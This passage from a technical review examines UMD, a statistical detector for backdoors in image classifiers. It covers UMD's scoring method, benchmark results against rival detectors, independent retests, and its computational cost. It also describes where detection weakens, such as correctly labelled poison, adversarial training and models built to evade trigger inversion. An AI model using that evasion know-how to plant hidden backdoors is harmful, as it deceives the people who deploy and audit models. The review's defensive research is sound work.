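With three infected pairs, the second term is large because their triggers also work on the fourth infected pair. Without that term, the algorithm would tend to stop at the two pairs that transfer best, because adding more would not improve the score.

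### Scoring the set against the remaining pairs

The algorithm always returns a set, even for a clean model, so UMD still has to test whether the set's triggers are unusually small. Let $z_a$ be the size of the trigger for pair $a$. UMD takes reciprocals, so that small triggers have large values, and computes the median and the MAD from the pairs outside the set only:

$$\sigma=\operatorname{med}_{b\notin A}\Big|z_b^{-1}-\operatorname{med}_{c\notin A}z_c^{-1}\Big|,\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{med}_{a\in A}z_a^{-1}-\operatorname{med}_{b\notin A}z_b^{-1}}{1.4826\,\sigma}$$

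It flags the model if $r$ exceeds a threshold corrected for the number of pairs outside the set. The threshold is about 3.2 when ten of 90 pairs are in the set.

In the four-digit example, suppose the infected pairs have mask norms of 16, 16, 20 and 20, and the clean pairs have norms of 25, 30, 40, 50, 60, 75, 80 and 100.

| Pairs used for the median and MAD | Median of $1/z$ | MAD of $1/z$ | Score |
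|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.0292 | 0.0163 | 1.38 for the smallest infected norm |
| The eight outside the set | 0.0183 | 0.0063 | 4.09 for the set |

With eight pairs outside the set, the threshold is 2.49. The infected pairs mask one another when the reference distribution includes all 12 pairs. Removing the set first leaves only clean pairs in the distribution, and the score is then well above the threshold.

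This works for any attack with a single trigger, because the trigger infects at most $K$ pairs and the set can hold all of them. PT-RED, which leaves the $K-1$ largest scores out of its fit, has no such guarantee for all-to-all attacks. It also selects the scores to leave out by their size, while UMD selects by transferability, so UMD can still remove an infected pair whose trigger size is unremarkable.

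The selection does not have to be perfect. If it finds seven of the ten infected pairs in a ten-class model and also selects three clean ones, only three of the 80 remaining pairs (under 4%) are infected, too few to move the median or the MAD much. The median of the selected set also stays within the range of the infected pairs' sizes as long as most of the selected pairs are infected.

Taking reciprocals removes the limit that applies to Neural Cleanse at a norm of zero, because a reciprocal can be arbitrarily large. But reciprocals also exaggerate ordinary differences between small clean norms, which would cause many false alarms if UMD tested each pair separately.

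The method needs several classes. With $K$ classes and $K$ pairs in the set, the reference distribution contains $K(K-2)$ pairs, which is 80 for ten classes but only three for the stop, yield and speed-limit classifier. With two classes, the reference distribution is empty. Expected transferability (ET), which evaluates each label separately, can handle that case.

### Detection rates on 280 attacked classifiers

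Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with five other detectors on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette. Every dataset had five attack settings:

- an all-to-one attack
- a random all-to-all attack
- three attacks in which some of the classes each had a random target (2, 5 or 8 classes on CIFAR-10, 3, 5 or 8 on Imagenette, and 20, 30 or 40 on GTSRB)

Each setting had ten classifiers trained with a faint X across the image and ten with a small patch. Two Imagenette settings left out the patch because it mostly failed there, so 280 attacked classifiers remained. Each of these attacks succeeded at least 78% of the time. Each dataset also had ten clean classifiers.

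The K-Arm detector inverts a trigger for each target label without assuming how many source classes the trigger affects. ABS finds neurons that strongly raise one label's output and inverts triggers that activate them. MNTD trains a second classifier on many networks, with and without backdoors, to recognise backdoored ones.

The first figure in each cell is the average detection rate over all five settings. The figure in brackets leaves out the all-to-one attacks.

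| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Clean models flagged, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | 91% (91%) | 91% (90%) | 85% (84%) | 10%, 10%, 20% |
| K-Arm | 74% (68%) | 87% (84%) | 77% (74%) | Fixed at about 5% |
| ABS | 37% (24%) | 20% (16%) | 72% (65%) | Fixed at about 5% |
| PT-RED | 41% (38%) | 51% (48%) | 27% (19%) | 30%, 80%, 20% |
| MNTD | 35% (33%) | 14% (11%) | 45% (43%) | Fixed at about 5% |
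| Neural Cleanse | 31% (25%) | 42% (31%) | 30% (16%) | 40%, 10%, 10% |

The all-to-one setting raises the Neural Cleanse averages considerably because it is the only one of the five settings the method was designed for. On CIFAR-10, even the lower multi-target rates overstate what Neural Cleanse detected. It flagged 20% to 30% of the models in each multi-target setting but 40% of the clean models, so a flag was no evidence of a backdoor. PT-RED had the same problem on GTSRB, where it flagged 30% to 55% of the multi-target models and 80% of the clean ones.

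MNTD detected none of the all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Xiang and colleagues trained it only on examples of all-to-one attacks, because there are far too many possible X2X mappings to cover.

K-Arm came closest to UMD. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it can recover a trigger that works on a single source-target pair, and an X2X attack is a group of such pairs sharing a trigger. K-Arm also had an advantage that a real defender would lack, because its threshold was chosen using the test results, to detect as many backdoored models as possible while keeping false alarms near 5%.

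But UMD flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%, which makes the comparison uneven in its favour. Part of the excess over the intended 5% comes from running the test twice, since two independent tests at 5% would flag nearly 10% of clean models. With the confidence level raised from 95% to 99.9%, UMD flagged only two of the 30, and its averages were 89% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB and 75% on Imagenette. It still led K-Arm by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, but it was barely ahead on GTSRB and trailed by two percentage points on Imagenette. UMD's main advantage over K-Arm is therefore that it sets its own threshold.

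The Imagenette figures also need some caution. Two of the settings had only ten models each, yet the paper reports a 5% detection rate for Neural Cleanse in one of them, which is impossible because the rate would have to be a multiple of 10%.

### Testing pairs without selecting a set

To measure the value of the selection step, Xiang and colleagues removed it. The first variant applied the MAD test to each of the 90 pairs in a CIFAR-10 model, with the same correction to the threshold. The second flagged a pair only if it also had one of the highest transferabilities to or from another pair, but did not grow a set. They tested 40 models with multi-target attacks and ten clean ones:

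| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Clean models flagged at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD test on every pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MAD test with a transferability check | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| UMD | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The plain test flagged every model, clean or backdoored, so its 100% detection rate doesn't show that it can distinguish them. Raising the confidence level did not help. Xiang and colleagues think a much higher threshold might separate the two groups, but a defender would have no way of knowing where to set it.

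The reciprocals could explain much of this. Suppose the trigger sizes in a clean ten-class model are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. A threshold of 3.25 on the sizes themselves would flag about 5% of clean models. The same threshold on their reciprocals would flag about 2.5% of clean pairs, and therefore about 90% of clean models. Class pairs that are naturally easy to confuse would cause more false alarms.

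This experiment is stronger evidence that the selection reduces false alarms than that it prevents masking. At most ten of the 90 pairs were infected, so masking would have been mild even without the selection, and a test that flags everything cannot reveal masking. UMD avoids the false alarms because one or two small triggers barely affect the median of a larger set.

### Which pairs UMD recovers

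A defender who wants to repair the model also needs to know which pairs are infected. Among the models that UMD flagged correctly, these are the average shares of infected pairs in its set:

| Dataset | All-to-one | Multi-target, fewest sources | Multi-target, middle | Multi-target, most sources | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 92% | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| GTSRB | 90% | 72% | 83% | 79% | 86% |
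| Imagenette | 96% | 87% | 75% | 70% | 65% |

On Imagenette, UMD flagged every all-to-all model but found only about two thirds of the infected pairs. Xiang and colleagues attribute the misses to natural weaknesses between classes, which they call intrinsic backdoors. If a small change that works for a clean pair also works for other pairs, that clean pair can take the place of an infected one. Such changes are most likely to transfer between pairs with the same target, since a feature of the target class may work on several sources. This transfer could also produce a set of clean pairs with small triggers, which would cause UMD to raise a false alarm.

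The PT-RED paper by Xiang and colleagues describes an extension that accounts for how often the model already confuses two classes. UMD lacks this adjustment, which might help with the same weaknesses.

UMD also found fewer infected pairs when there were fewer poisoned training images. When an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 used 1,500 instead of the usual 3,000, UMD still flagged all ten models, but the share of infected pairs it found fell from 92% to 70%. The attack had not worked well on some pairs, which made them harder to distinguish from clean ones.

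Xiang and colleagues also used the triggers recovered for the detected pairs to apply Neural Cleanse's unlearning method to CIFAR-10 models with multi-target attacks. Average attack success fell to 11.2% or less in every setting, while average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that unlearning can remove an all-to-all backdoor once inversion has found its trigger. They tried this only on CIFAR-10, where UMD found the most pairs.

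### Several triggers and other variations

UMD assumes one trigger, so it does not apply directly to N-to-N attacks. Xiang and colleagues extended it by selecting five sets in turn and leaving all of them out of the reference distribution. They tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models, each with three patches that sent every class to three different labels. The extended version flagged all ten models and identified 28 of the 30 triggers. It also flagged two sets that matched no trigger.

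In this experiment, 27 of the 90 pairs were infected. Masking could return with more triggers, because the defender must choose in advance how many sets to remove. If eight labels had their own triggers, 72 pairs would be infected. Even if each of the five removed sets contained all nine pairs of one trigger, 27 of the 45 pairs left for comparison would be infected, which is more than half. The defender could remove more sets, but if every label had its own trigger, there would be no clean pairs to compare against.

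UMD also detected eight of ten attacks with a single infected pair, although it always selects at least three pairs. The planted trigger often also worked on other source classes, in some cases more than 80% of the time, so there were other pairs for it to transfer to. If an attacker prevented this spread, UMD would have fewer pairs to detect.

The other tests on CIFAR-10 changed the trigger or the poisoning method:

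| Attack | Mapping | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger blended over the whole image | Four multi-target settings | 90% in each |
| Invisible trigger that varies from image to image (ISSBA) | All-to-one | 100% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | All-to-one | 60% |

For blended triggers and for WaNet, which warps the image, Xiang and colleagues reverse-engineered a change to the network's internal features instead of its input. They report generally high detection rates for WaNet too. The 60% detection rate for correctly labelled poison is the clearest weakness in these results, but none of the attacks was designed to lower the transferability between infected pairs, the statistic on which the method depends.

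### Tests by other groups

In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, UMD's accuracy barely changed between all-to-one and all-to-all attacks. The accuracy of MM-BD, which compares maximum margins, fell from 79.3% on all-to-one attacks to 48.7% on all-to-all attacks, and ABS's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 30.4%. These results support the claim that UMD does not depend on how the attacker assigns target labels.

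But UMD's 76.1% on all-to-all attacks is well below what the original benchmark suggests. On CIFAR-10, UMD detected 95% of all-to-all models with a 10% false-alarm rate, which would give 92.5% accuracy on an evenly split test set. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 74.6%. Their comparison used a wider range of triggers than the original benchmark, which had only a faint X and a patch. This may explain the gap, since transferability cannot help if inversion fails to recover the trigger.

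UMD did even worse when the attacker had used adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small adversarial changes by including them in training. It was 58.0% accurate on all-to-one attacks and 57.7% on all-to-all attacks, compared with 50% for guessing. TRODO scored 87.3% and 86.1%.

They also used TrojAI, a benchmark from the US research agency IARPA in which about half the models have backdoors. Its triggers include patterns and image filters, and some work only under particular conditions.

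| TrojAI round | UMD | K-Arm | TRODO | Time per model for UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 91.3% | 86.2% | Over 9 hours |
| 1 | 79.2% | 90.0% | 85.7% | Over 9 hours |
| 2 | 75.2% | 76.0% | 78.1% | At least 5 hours |
| 3 | 61.3% | 79.0% | 77.2% | Over 5 hours |
| 4 | 56.9% | 82.0% | 82.8% | At least 25 hours |

K-Arm beat UMD in every round, the reverse of the original comparison, and took less than half an hour per model. In the last two rounds, UMD was not much better than guessing.

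*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), an attack paper about networks converted to lower-precision weights, includes a smaller test of UMD. The test covered nine models, each with one infected label, across three architectures and three datasets. UMD found every infected pair in six models, but the paper counts only four as detected because the other two scored below the threshold. Neural Cleanse gave scores above 2 for seven of the nine.

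One of the four is doubtful because its score was 3.43, below the threshold of about 4.7 that the formula in *UMD* gives for its 200 classes.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection* also tested 18 models designed to evade trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse scored all of them below 2, and UMD scored only two above 3.5. UMD gave one of these a score of 6.22 and found all 99 of its infected pairs. It gave the other a score of 8.00, but none of the pairs it reported were infected. A defender would have been right to reject the second model, but repairing the reported pairs would probably not have removed the backdoor.

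### The cost of inverting every pair

The number of inversions grows with the square of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues report these times per model on a single graphics card:

| Dataset | Classes | Pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90 | 0.3 hours |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1,806 | 2.5 hours |
| Imagenette | 10 | 90 | 4.3 hours |

Larger images account for most of the difference between the two ten-class datasets. A model with all 1,000 ImageNet classes has 999,000 pairs. Inverting them all would take about five and a half years on one card at the rate measured on Imagenette, whose images also come from ImageNet. The transferability table would also have nearly a trillion entries.

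Xiang and colleagues suggest borrowing faster searches from K-Arm, which tries every candidate briefly before concentrating on the promising ones, or from L-RED, which learns a weight for each source class. A similar shortcut has worked in object detection, where a network locates objects as well as naming them. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), older scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN uses a few clean images to choose the most suspicious class pairs, then inverts triggers only for those. It finished in a few hundred seconds and averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, compared with 61% for the older methods.

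UMD could not use this shortcut unchanged, because its median and MAD have to come from clean pairs. If a defender inverted only the most suspicious pairs, the reference distribution would be full of pairs that are infected or naturally weak. Adding a random sample of other pairs would help, much as Neural Cleanse adds 100 random labels in its faster search.

Popovic and colleagues also search for triggers one source class at a time when testing for all-to-all attacks, but they judge the model by the most successful trigger found for any source-target pair. They report perfect detection scores on all their datasets. Their search limits the trigger's size and measures its success within that limit, so they do not need the other pairs to define a normal size.

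### Detectors that skip trigger inversion

Two methods from May 2026 avoid the search over pairs by examining the last part of the network. HTell, from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), uses random probing to look for anomalies there. Its all-to-all test covered 700 backdoored models across seven architectures, ten attacks and two datasets. The UMD benchmark had only 50 all-to-all models.

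DFBScanner, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), inspects the final layer's parameters. In an all-to-all attack, the parameters for every class contain anomalies, so the method uses a separate configuration for that case.

Both methods normally set their thresholds using other models. HTell uses a small collection of clean and backdoored models, which UMD does not need. If a defender has only a batch of downloaded models, DFBScanner can instead use a z-score to find outliers among their scores. A z-score depends on a mean and a standard deviation, so if several models in the batch had backdoors, masking could occur between models instead of labels.
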